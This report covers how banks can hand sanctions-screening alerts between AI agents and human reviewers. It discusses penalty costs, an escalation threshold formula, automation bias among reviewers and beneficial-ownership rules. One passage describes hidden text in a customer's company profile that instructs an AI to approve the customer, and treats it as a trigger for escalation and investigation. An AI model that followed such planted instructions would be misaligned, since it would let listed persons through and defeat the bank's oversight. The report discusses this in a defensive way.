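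A bank that counted only its fines would ignore the week an innocent customer loses. It would then escalate and freeze too readily, which would harm people with names like Abdurrahman Nadir's.

### What misses have cost

The US figures in the table apply to breaches of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. OFAC set the fixed sum of $377,700 in January 2025, and the alternative of twice the value of the transaction comes from the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026), the 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown kept the statistics office from publishing the inflation figure needed to update them.

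When a bank wrongly clears an alert and lets through a small payment, its conduct affects the penalty far more than the size of the payment does. For a single $10,000 payment, the penalty calculation starts at half the transaction, or $5,000, if the bank reports the breach itself and OFAC doesn't consider the case egregious. It starts at $377,700 if the case is egregious and the bank didn't disclose it.

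IMG Academy, a sports boarding school in Florida, agreed in February 2026 to pay $1.72 million under a different statute, which covers drug traffickers. OFAC (2026) counted 89 apparent violations involving two parents on its sanctions list who had ties to a Mexican drug cartel. The parents had given the school full names that matched the list, but the school didn't screen anyone. It told OFAC as soon as it found out, but OFAC had already opened an investigation, so the disclosure didn't count as voluntary. The settlement averages about $19,000 per apparent violation.

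Interactive Brokers, an online broker, agreed in July 2025 to pay $11,832,136 in a sanctions settlement, according to OFAC (2025). The law firm Willkie (2025) describes two failures that occurred after the software had raised correct alerts. In one, a staff member dismissed an alert on a customer under Venezuela-related sanctions as a false positive and processed ten currency transactions. In the other, two transfers worth about $339,000 went through for a person under Syria-related sanctions while the alert waited for a reviewer, a delay that OFAC attributed to "a lack of resources". These two failures don't explain the size of the settlement, which covered 12,367 apparent violations, according to Baker Botts' *Beyond the Fine*.

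Britain's OFSI sets penalties differently. Under its *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, updated in February 2026, it rates the severity of the breach and the firm's conduct, then uses both ratings to place the case at one of four levels. The lowest level usually brings a private warning letter, and the next a published notice without a fine. At the third level the penalty starts at up to 75% of the maximum, and at the fourth between 75% and 100%.

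The maximum penalty may soon double to £2 million or the whole value of the breach. Thomson (2026), OFSI's director, announced the agency's plan in *New and updated enforcement framework*. The change needs primary legislation, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation expands enforcement powers*, and a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026), written after 5 June, still called it a proposal.

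In the Halifax case, the account received £76,000, of which £75,000 arrived in the four days after a human reviewer misread the customer's status. OFSI decided that the bank had reasonable cause to suspect a breach from the day of that review, and counted this against it. The penalty would have been £320,000, about four times the money that moved, but OFSI cut it by 50% because the bank's voluntary disclosure was prompt and complete. Under the current guidance, the discount for disclosure and co-operation is at most 30%, plus 20% for settling and up to 20% for giving OFSI an early account of the facts.

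Most British penalties are modest. Mondaq reports 11 between September 2024 and May 2026, totalling £2.6 million. One exceeded £1 million, so the other ten averaged less than £160,000. After a miss, the bank also has to search its old records for similar cases and repair its controls, and the listed person has had the use of the money.

### The chance at which clearing becomes cheaper

Suppose an agent has read an alert and proposes to clear it. The bank can let the clearance stand or send the case to a person. The cheaper choice depends on five quantities:

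- *p*, the chance that the customer is the listed person, given everything in the file
- *M*, the cost of a miss
- *r*, the share of true matches that a reviewer catches
- *c*, the cost of a review
- *d*, the cost of delaying an innocent customer

If the clearance stands, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If a person reviews the case, the bank always pays *c*. The customer is innocent with probability 1 − *p*, and the delay then costs *d*. The customer is listed with probability *p*, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − *r* of such people. The expected cost of escalating is therefore:

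*c* + (1 − *p*) × *d* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *M*

Clearing is cheaper if *p* × *M* is less than this sum. Moving every term that contains *p* to one side gives the threshold:

*p* < (*c* + *d*) / (*r* × *M* + *d*)

If a review costs $20, a delay costs $5, a miss costs $500,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of true matches, a case should be escalated when the probability of a true match is above 25 / 450,005, or about 1 in 18,000. These inputs are illustrative, and a bank would have to find its own.

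If an agent is 99% confident in a clearance and that confidence is well calibrated, *p* is 1 in 100. Letting the clearance stand then has an expected cost of $5,000. Reviewing it has an expected cost of about $525, nearly all of it from matches the reviewer would miss. With the other inputs unchanged, letting the clearance stand would be the cheaper choice only if a miss cost less than about $2,800.

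The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Clear only if the chance of a true match is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 18,000 |
| A miss costs $50,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| A miss costs $5 million | 1 in 180,000 |
| A review costs $100 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Delaying an innocent customer costs $500 | 1 in 870 |
| The reviewer catches 50% of true matches | 1 in 10,000 |
| The reviewer catches 5% of true matches | 1 in 1,000 |

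The cost of delay strongly affects when a bank should hold a payment. If an innocent customer loses $500 because a payment arrives late, the bank should tolerate about 20 times as much risk before holding it. Reviewer quality matters less than one might expect, because even an inattentive reviewer costs little compared with a miss. But if the reviewer catches nothing (*r* = 0), the money spent on review is wasted.

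*M* can also grow after an alert is cleared, although the formula treats it as a fixed cost per alert. If the bank adds a wrongly cleared customer to its false hit list, the list suppresses later alerts on that customer too, and the cost grows with every payment. An agent that is allowed to clear alerts should therefore not be able to add anyone to that list. If it can, the bank has to use a much higher *M*.

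### One agent, two queues

To use the threshold, a bank needs to know how often a cleared alert is a miss. That depends on the agent's miss rate and on prevalence, the share of alerts that are true matches.

If one alert in 1,000 is a true match, 100,000 alerts contain 100 listed people, and an agent with a 2% miss rate clears two of them. If the agent also clears nearly all the false alerts, about one cleared alert in 50,000 is a miss. That is below the threshold of 1 in 18,000, so the bank is better off letting the clearances stand.

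If one alert in 100 is a true match, just 10,000 alerts will contain 100 listed people and produce two misses. About one cleared alert in 5,000 is then a miss, so a person should review every alert. The agent is equally good in both cases. With these inputs, the bank should let the agent clear alerts only where fewer than about one in 360 is a true match.

Requiring a human to confirm every decision may therefore be right for some queues, while letting agents close alerts may be right for others. Prevalence is probably very low in a nightly check of ordinary retail customers, but it may not be for payments to a region where many companies are under sanctions. Better screening software also raises prevalence, because it removes false alerts and keeps the true ones. A bank that improves its matching should therefore recalculate whether the agent may still clear the remaining alerts.

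A queue-wide average can also hide a riskier group of alerts. In Huyut's test, DeepSeek missed 3.6% of the listed people whose birth dates had a minor discrepancy. Suppose that one in ten alerts with a matching name and a swapped day and month, like Nadir's, is a true match. If the model missed 3.6% of those matches and cleared all the innocent customers, about one in 250 of its clearances would be a miss. The bank should escalate such alerts even if the queue-wide average looks excellent.

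A bank can hardly confirm that the chance of a cleared alert being a true match is as low as 1 in 18,000 by reviewing cleared alerts. Reviewing 54,000 of them without finding or overlooking a miss would be just enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below that threshold. At five minutes each, the review would take 4,500 hours. It is more practical to measure the miss rate with planted alerts, estimate how common true matches are from past cases, and multiply the two.

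### Whether a bank may price a breach

A compliance officer could reject this calculation. The law forbids a bank to deal with a listed person without a licence or exemption, and it doesn't allow one breach in 18,000 alerts because reviewing the rest would have cost too much. Under strict liability, a bank can't defend itself by showing that the miss was a reasonable risk. A spreadsheet that puts a dollar value on each missed person would also look terrible in an investigation.

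But banks make this trade-off even if they don't write it down. Reviewers have limited hours, and an hour spent on a hopeless alert isn't available for a plausible one. A bank that sets its matching threshold at 85 instead of 80 accepts that some listed people will raise no alert, and implicitly judges how much a miss matters. The authorities also expect some selection. OFAC recommends "effective, risk-based controls" in its IMG Academy notice, and OFSI encourages firms to optimise their controls relative to their risk.

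The reply works for deciding where reviewers should look, but it doesn't justify letting a payment through once someone at the bank has real grounds to think the customer is listed. The bank then has to stop and check whether they are, whatever result the formula gives.

The staff who benefit from a smaller review budget shouldn't set *M* by themselves. Suppose a bank counts only its own expected fines, and believes that an authority would discover one miss in 20 and fine it $250,000 for each one discovered. *M* is then $12,500, and the threshold rises from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 450, which is about 40 times as permissive. The bank would save money by ignoring the harm that sanctions exist to prevent.

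### Cases that always go to a person

The formula is useless when nobody can estimate *p* well, and some features of a file indicate that *p* is hard to estimate. A bank can make these features fixed triggers in its software, so that any one of them sends the case to a person, however confident the agent is.

| Trigger | Why the agent shouldn't decide | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing birth date | The agent would have to clear on the name alone | Does another identifier settle it? |
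| Conflicting sources | At least one source is wrong, perhaps the one the agent relied on | Which record is right, and why do they differ? |
| Doubt about a name variant | Models often make this mistake | Could both spellings come from one original name? |
| Instructions found inside a document | The text may have changed the agent's answer | Who wrote it, and which other cases does it affect? |

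**A birth date may be missing** from the customer's record or from the list entry. If the customer's is missing, the agent can send a standard request for it and keep the alert open, which saves a review. If the list entry has none, asking the customer for more details may not help, and a person has to look for other evidence. List entries without birth dates may become rarer if OFAC keeps cleaning up its list.

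**Conflicting sources** include two documents with different birth years, or a news report that someone was removed from a sanctions list that still names them. The Halifax reviewer faced this kind of conflict. An agent that finds any claim that someone was removed from a list should attach the current official entry and escalate.

Even a large difference between the customer's birth date and the listed one should not clear an alert by itself when several other details match. Suppose that 1% of listed people have a badly wrong date, either on the list or in their papers. If the chance of a match was 1 in 1,000 before anyone compared the dates, the difference reduces it to about 1 in 100,000, and the agent can clear the alert. If the name is rare and the home town agrees, the chance might have started at 1 in 10. The same difference then reduces it only to about 1 in 900, which is well above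 the threshold.

**Doubt about a name variant** should count as a reason to escalate even when the model's final answer is "different". The software could escalate whenever the model is less than certain, or when the two names could be transliterations of one original. The case should go to someone who can read the original script. A reviewer who knows no Arabic may catch hardly any of the matches that depend on an Arabic spelling, which lowers the *r* in the formula.

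**Instructions inside a document** need different treatment because they may already have influenced the agent's summary. If a company profile contains hidden text instructing an AI system to approve the customer, the reviewer should receive the original document and start afresh, without the agent's recommendation. The bank should also reopen earlier clearances in which the agent read the same text. The customer may have innocently copied the text from a template, but a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening is a reason to investigate the customer more closely.

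The software should check for these triggers independently of the agent, because an agent that has misread a file may not notice a reason to escalate. Ordinary code can easily find a missing date, but hidden instructions are much harder to detect, and no filter will catch all of them.

With these triggers, if a third of the list entries in a queue lacked a birth date, a third of the alerts would go to people, and the agent might save little. A bank that can't accept this should buy better data or ask customers for more details before it weakens the trigger. OFSI counted it against Bank of Scotland that its sanctions screening didn't use all the relevant information the bank already held.

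### What to hold, and for how long

Escalating a case does little good if the money moves before a person decides, so the bank should choose what to hold based on what could happen during that wait.

For a new customer, the bank only needs to leave the account unopened. Nadir has to wait, but no money passes through the bank. For a single payment, the bank holds only that payment and lets the customer's unrelated business continue, unless the alert is about the customer.

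An alert about an existing customer is harder to handle. The Halifax account made 20 outgoing payments totalling £1,383.39, or about £69 each, and received four totalling £76,000. Holding only the incoming money would have stopped 98% of the value and still left an innocent customer able to buy food, which makes it attractive when the evidence is weak. But OFSI counted the small payments as breaches too. If the name and other identifiers agree, the bank should hold everything until a reviewer has checked the alert.

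Each handoff also needs a deadline. These are suggestions, not legal requirements: a few hours for a payment, ending before that day's payment cutoff; the end of the working day for an alert on an active account; and two working days for a new application. The agent should note in the file what a delay would affect, such as Nadir's supplier payment on Friday, so the reviewer can tell urgent cases from routine ones.

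When the time for review runs out, the software should pass the case to a more senior person and keep the payment on hold. If the timer released the payment instead, payments would go through unreviewed whenever reviewers fell behind.

The bank should count the 10 business days OFAC allows for reporting blocked property from the day of the alert, so that a slow review doesn't make the report late. British firms should report a suspected breach as soon as practicable, and OFSI accepts an early report with partial information if the firm is still working out the facts. An agent can draft that first report while the investigation continues.

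### When the queue is full

Setting a deadline for reviews doesn't increase the number of cases a team can handle. If an agent escalates 500 cases a day and the team can handle 400, the backlog reaches 2,000 after 20 working days, and a new case waits five days. The bank will then be under pressure to let the agent clear more cases or to spend less time on each review.

With the illustrative inputs, the formula favors reviewing an alert even if it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a true match, because the review prevents an expected loss of $450 and costs about $25, including the delay to the customer. A bank with a long queue of such alerts is short of staff, and hiring more would cost less than leaving the alerts unreviewed. Hiring and training may take months, so the bank needs a plan for the meantime.

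The first step is to decide the order of the queue. Alerts on accounts where money can still move should come first, because the harm can grow with every payment. Among held cases, the most likely matches and those where a delay does the most harm should come before the rest. Willkie reports that Interactive Brokers had no clear procedure for setting this order, so its reviewers had little guidance when alerts piled up.

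Next, the bank can slow the arrival of new alerts by postponing account openings or suspending a product that produces many of them. It can also borrow trained staff from other teams. Payments already on hold stay on hold during these steps. Interactive Brokers, by contrast, let two transfers go through before anyone had reviewed the alert.

Holding everything for weeks also does harm, since nearly all the people in the queue are innocent. So the bank should set a limit in advance, such as a median wait of two days, at which a named manager has to add reviewers or stop taking on new business. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own threshold to shorten the queue.

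### Models that learn when to defer

The formula uses one value of *r* for all reviewers and all alerts. But reviewers differ, and someone who is excellent at checking company ownership may be poor at matching Arabic names. Researchers who study "learning to defer" try to estimate such differences from past decisions and send each case to whoever is likely to make the less serious mistake.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to bank account fraud. Its system, DeCCaF, first learns from past cases how likely each analyst is to make an error on a given kind of case. It needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which suits banks because they rarely have several people review the same file. An optimisation program then assigns a batch of cases to the analysts or the model so as to minimise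 the total expected cost of errors, without giving any analyst more cases than they can handle. The program assigns different costs to missing a fraud and wrongly refusing a customer.

The researchers tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts under several assumptions about costs and capacity. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. That is a useful gain, but simulated analysts don't get tired or come to trust the model too much.

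DeCCaF's capacity limit is its most useful feature for sanctions work. A fixed threshold can send 500 cases to a team that can review only 400. DeCCaF would send the team the 400 cases where human review is expected to help most, but it would let the model decide the other 100. A bank would have to change this so that any case with a trigger stays on hold, even if no analyst is free.

Banks also get much less feedback on sanctions decisions than on fraud decisions. A bank often finds out about fraud when a customer complains or a loan goes unpaid, but a listed person whom it has wrongly cleared has no reason to report the mistake. If the bank trained a deferral model on its reviewers' past decisions, the model would treat their undiscovered misses as correct clearances and might send similar cases to the same reviewers. Planted alerts with known answers would help, but a bank would need many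 of them for each reviewer and each kind of name. Until it has them, it could use a learned model to choose which analyst gets a case, and use the fixed triggers and the threshold to decide when to escalate.

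## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

The escalation formula used an illustrative figure of 90% for the share of true matches a reviewer catches. Nobody seems to have measured the real share for sanctions alerts that an agent has already judged. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, finds that earlier work on AI and money laundering has emphasised algorithms and compliance, leaving a gap on how analysts behave. In *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) ran an experiment on whether 52 compliance employees of a Georgian bank worked better with an AI tool than without one. That comparison doesn't show whether they would notice the tool's mistakes.

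Banks rely on this assumption anyway. Moody's reports in *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers* that many compliance officers have told their regulators that AI will support investigators rather than replace them. The evidence on whether people catch a computer's mistakes comes mostly from other work, such as checking documents, choosing borrowers and treating patients. It suggests that 90% is too optimistic for many kinds of error.

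### Why reviewers miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice and discount the evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, distinguishes two kinds of error. A person may act on wrong advice, such as a recommendation to clear Abdurrahman Nadir because "the dates of birth differ". A person may also overlook something the machine didn't flag, such as a second date of birth further down the list entry.

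The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things because they are rare, and it occurs even without automation. An analyst who has just cleared a thousand innocent customers expects the next one to be innocent too, and needs less evidence to clear them. When an agent recommends clearing a listed person, both effects make the analyst more likely to approve the mistake.

### Obvious errors and errors about rules

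The experiment closest to alert review is probably one on company reports. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, which the worker had to accept or reject. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

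The workers caught 82% of errors such as a confused digit, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors where the figure broke a rule for what counted as a valid answer, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. There were only ten tables, so each percentage is based on very few examples.

An agent that clears Nadir because of his birth date gets a rule wrong, as DeepSeek did in most of its misses in Huyut's test. The dates differ, so the reviewer will catch the error only by remembering the policy. If an agent missed 2% of listed people and a person reviewed every clearance, the miss rate would fall to about 1.4% if reviewers caught 31% of the wrong clearances, and to about 0.4% if they caught 82%.

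The workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, about the time a 90% cut would leave for reviewing a sanctions alert. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones, so a bank couldn't find the missed errors by looking for unusually quick approvals.

Bank analysts may do better than online workers because they have more training and more at stake. But four of the last seven figures the AI gave the workers were wrong, and errors that frequent give a reviewer good reason to stay alert. Analysts who review sanctions clearances almost never find an error, so they may be less alert.

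### When a true match is one in thousands

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified photographs of white blood cells as cancerous or normal without AI advice. For most of the test, 10% of the cells shown to one group were cancerous, and the researchers told the students so. On average, these students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

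When the researchers took the majority answer of up to seven students, the miss rate at 10% prevalence rose, because a majority vote amplifies errors that most people make. A bank's four-eye review works differently, since either person can stop a clearance. But two reviewers, like two models, can make the same mistakes. If each misses 51% of true matches and their errors are unrelated, the pair would miss about 26%. They would probably miss more if they work from the same queue and both expect matches to be rare.

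True matches are much rarer at a bank. If one alert in 1,000 is a true match and the agent misses 2% of true matches, only about one proposed clearance in 50,000 is wrong. A better agent would make wrong clearances rarer still, and reviewers might then catch an even smaller share of them. The students' 51% doesn't predict how bank staff would perform, because comparing two documents is easier than judging a cell from a photograph. But the direction of the effect is well established. Earlier studies cited in the paper found it among trained staff in radiology and airport baggage screening.

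This seriously weakens the case for having a person confirm every clearance. Reviewers who see fewer, more suspicious cases fare better under this effect. Suppose the agent at the invented bank closes 90% of the 5,000 false alerts and escalates the other 500 along with the five true ones. About one in 100 of the cases that reach a person is then a true match, instead of one in 1,000. However, people then check only a sample of the agent's own clearances.

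### How much expertise protects

Experts seem to resist bad advice better than the public does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task that matched their real work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI was wrong on easy items, the West Point participants' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's.

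However, clinicians were also susceptible to automation bias. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians first decided three cases alone, then six with an AI's predictions. For half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to them.

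The table gives the results for the conditions the AI got wrong.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. The last row matters just as much for a handoff, because the clinicians missed more needed treatments when the AI gave no advice than when they had no AI. They may have taken the lack of advice to mean that the AI had found nothing. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference properly.

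An escalated alert could have the same effect. If the agent reports a variant spelling and a different nationality but leaves the birth date unresolved, the reviewer may take the birth date less seriously than the two findings. The risk is probably lower if the agent escalates the whole alert without findings. In an earlier wildlife conservation study that Jabbour and colleagues cite, the AI showed either all of its advice or none, and deferring reduced the harm from wrong advice.

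### Reviewers who ignore good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested people much closer to banking and found a different problem. It recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

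Some participants decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed both AIs' advice equally. The generic AI shifted their choices against women and Italians, so human oversight didn't remove its bias.

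Yet they also largely ignored the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but people can distrust a system in general and still absorb its prejudices.

The numbers don't apply directly to sanctions screening, because choosing a borrower is a prediction and matching a name to a list is a question of fact. But the warning about bias still applies. An agent that flags Arabic names too readily could make its reviewers more suspicious of those names, even if the bank has told the reviewers about the problem.

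### What AI help can still add

Analysts may still do better with AI than without it. In a 2025 Bank for International Settlements paper, *Efficacy of AI RAG tools for complex information extraction and data annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues had three financial analysts answer questions about large banks from thousands of pages of reports. When the analysts searched by hand, they took 4.0 minutes per question, and 52.9% of their answers agreed with those of a research team that had studied the same reports at length. When they had to accept a chatbot's first answer, they took 0.3 minutes and agreement was 58.9%. When they could question the chatbot further or open the reports, they took 1.2 minutes and agreement was 65.9%.

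That is a 70% saving in time with better answers, but well short of the 90% that Amalgamated Bank projects for level 1. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the analysts had already seen the last set of questions at least two weeks earlier. Three people are also too few to generalise from. The analyst who knew most about the subject scored lower with the chatbot (66.7%) than without it (72.9%), while the one with the most AI experience improved from 33.3% to 75.0%.

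A bank can reasonably expect similar help finding a shareholder list or a date in a long filing. The experiment doesn't show that analysts catch the tool's mistakes. When they could choose whether to open the original reports, they did so for only 24% of the easy questions and just under 40% of the others.

### What the handoff file should contain

If people often fail to check, the file should make checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Showing two birth dates side by side is therefore more useful than a paragraph explaining why they are compatible.

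The file for Nadir might look like this. No experiment has tested the whole design, so the last column gives the basis for each part.

| Part of the file | Nadir's case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question to decide | Does a birth certificate confirm 3 May 1981? | Reasoned proposal |
| Raw records beside the list entry | Passport scan next to the full entry, with every name and date visible | Indirect experimental support, from studies of easy checking |
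| Evidence for a match | Day and month swapped; first name a variant spelling; same surname | Reasoned proposal |
| Evidence against | Born in Gaziantep, while the entry gives Mosul | Reasoned proposal |
| What the agent did not find | No birth certificate on file; no photograph of the listed man | Reasoned proposal, prompted by the clinicians' response to silence |
| Deadline | Thursday, because a supplier's payment is due on Friday | Reasoned proposal |

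The software should copy the raw records directly from the bank's systems and the official list. If the agent retyped them, a misread birth year would appear on both sides of the reviewer's screen. Investigators in other fields also seem to want the original records. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that analysts who work out whether crimes are connected frequently checked the AI's suggestions with their usual methods.

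The entry for what the agent didn't find should separate "searched and found nothing" from "did not search", because an empty result from the Turkish company register is weak evidence, while a register the agent never opened provides none. The file should also state the reason for the escalation in words, such as "the policy does not allow clearing on a swapped date", so that the reviewer doesn't have to guess why the agent escalated the case.

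### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The software can hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment. This step has more experimental support than any other part of the design. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice reduces over-reliance. The step also takes less work than a full manual review, because the agent still collects the records.

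Human reviewers don't catch all of an AI's errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, and in 38 of those 67 their first estimate had been on the correct side. The study therefore reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560). Because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, this doesn't mean that the experts resisted 93% of wrong advice.

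More than half of the changes were for the worse, which suggests a possible further safeguard. The software could send an alert to a second person if a reviewer first judges it a possible match, then decides to clear it after seeing the agent's recommendation. The extra work might be modest, since all changes in the tumour study made up 12% of assessments.

The reviewer could also give the first judgment as a probability instead of a yes or no. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people on a medical labelling platform classified cells, 20% of which were cancerous. Groups of nine who answered yes or no missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Other groups gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected using cells with known answers. These groups missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the normal ones. For individuals, giving probabilities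 made little difference, and few banks can put nine reviewers on one alert. Still, probabilities from two reviewers might show that both had doubts, even if both would have cleared the alert.

### Effort, time and authority

Escalating an alert should take no more work than clearing it. Beck and colleagues asked half of their workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and those workers let more errors through. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. That trade would be bad for a bank, since a miss is far worse than a needless review. If clearing takes one click and escalating takes a page of explanation, the bank is encouraging misses. It could let the reviewer escalate with one click and ask for the reasons afterwards.

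The right amount of time per case is less certain. In the same experiment, workers who spent longer on the whole task let fewer errors through once the analysis controlled for their other characteristics, but time and accuracy were almost unrelated in a simple comparison. In the tumour study, time pressure left the rate of harmful changes at about 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These findings don't justify a fixed minimum such as two minutes. A sensible starting point is to time careful reviewers on each kind of alert, set the daily workload from that, and look into anyone who regularly finishes too fast to have read the records. Moody's warns that examiners may compare what a bank has said about its use of AI with what it does, and a bank would find it hard to explain a queue of cases approved in ten seconds each.

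Bonuses are unlikely to make up for a heavy workload. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only £0.75.

A reviewer also needs the authority to stop a payment immediately, without asking the manager whose customer is waiting. None of these experiments tested this, but interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment give some grounds for it. Participants put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair when the two conflicted. A reviewer with the authority to hold payments may still hesitate to use it if every hold brings a complaint from the sales team. The bank should state in writing that nobody will penalise a reviewer for a hold made in good faith, and check that reviewers do hold payments.

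### Feedback to the agent's owner and the reviewer

The professionals in those interviews also complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, and most sanctions reviewers don't find out either.

Feedback can change how people judge rare cases. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, participants judged whether images showed cancerous cells, and for a third of the images they saw the right answer after responding. When 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, as in the rest of the task, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A bank could use the same method by giving reviewers regular practice in which half the alerts are true matches, or by planting test cases in the queue. The experimental support is limited to cell images, at a prevalence far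 above that of true matches in a sanctions queue.

Training reviewers to spot a bad agent is less promising. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. So the bank should also send corrections to whoever owns the agent and can change or suspend it.

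*Managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening level 1 compliance* proposes a permanent record of the agent's first recommendation, the evidence it gave, and the analyst's final decision. The record would be more useful if it also included the reviewer's first judgment and a short code for what went wrong, such as "misread date", "missed record" or "broke policy". If five reviewers in a week mark "broke policy" on swapped birth dates, the owner can replace that part of the agent's work with a date rule, so reviewers no longer have to catch that error. Nobody has tested this arrangement either, and it will only find errors that at least one reviewer noticed.

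## Handing off beneficial-ownership checks

Reviewers can catch mistakes only in the alerts they receive. If an agent fails to discover that a listed person owns part of the holding company behind Abdurrahman Nadir's textile firm, the bank never screens that person's name. The software raises no alert, so human review and the other safeguards for alerts never apply.

Such a mistake is easy to make because the answer depends on many steps. The agent has to trace, layer by layer, who owns the foreign holding company that owns 60% of Nadir's firm. If it picks the wrong company in the foreign register at the start, all its later findings will be about that wrong company.

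Registers may also be wrong or incomplete. Open Ownership, a non-profit that promotes ownership transparency, writes in *Leveraging shareholder data for beneficial ownership transparency* that companies' declarations about interests held through several layers often can't be verified. Checking the declared owners' passports doesn't solve this. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment firms vet merchants, points out that an ownership structure can be incomplete even if the people the company disclosed are real.

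A person can also control a company without being listed as a shareholder. They may have an agreement with the listed shareholders, or use a nominee, who is listed as a shareholder but holds the shares on their behalf.

### What counts as ownership or control

Article 51 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, *Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024), requires banks to identify as beneficial owners anyone who has an ownership interest in a company and anyone who controls it. Banks must look for control by other means "independently of and in parallel to" ownership, so an agent can't stop once it has found a large shareholder.

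Article 52, *Beneficial ownership through ownership interest*, sets the threshold at 25% or more of the shares, voting rights or other ownership interest. For an indirect interest, the bank multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds the results. In an example from the law firm Hogan Lovells, a person who holds 15% of a company through one chain and 15% through another has 30% and is a beneficial owner. Somebody who owned half of Nadir's holding company would likewise have 50% × 60% = 30% of his firm.

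Article 53, *Beneficial ownership through control*, defines control as the possibility to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions. Holding half the shares plus one is enough, as is having the right to appoint most of the board.

Article 54, *Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure*, covers chains that combine control at one layer with a smaller stake at another, and it takes precedence over multiplying the stakes. A person is a beneficial owner of the customer if they control a company with a direct 25% stake in the customer, or if they hold a 25% stake in a company that controls the customer. Someone with 40% of Nadir's holding company would have only 24% of his firm by multiplication, but would still count as a beneficial owner because the holding company's 60% stake gives it control of the firm.

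A bank should program these tests from the regulation itself. The law firm William Fry summarises the threshold for direct shareholdings as 25% plus one share, but Article 52 sets it at 25% or more. An agent programmed from that summary would miss a shareholder with exactly 25%.

OFAC's 50 percent rule determines whether US sanctions block a company that is not on any sanctions list. Since 13 August 2014, the rule has covered any entity that one or more blocked persons own "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more", as quoted in White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*. Before that date, OFAC had informally advised that a company was not blocked if its blocked owners reached 50% only when their stakes were combined. OFAC now combines their stakes even if the owners are under different sanctions programmes, according to the law blog Subject to Inquiry's *Unpacking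 OFAC's Revised Guidance Regarding Its 50 Percent Rule* (2014).

Under OFAC's 50% rule, a company isn't automatically blocked if blocked persons control it but own less than 50% of it. But US persons still can't deal with a blocked individual who acts for the company. For example, they can't enter into a contract that a blocked executive signs on its behalf (OFAC, 2014). An agent therefore needs to record who signs for the customer as well as who owns it.

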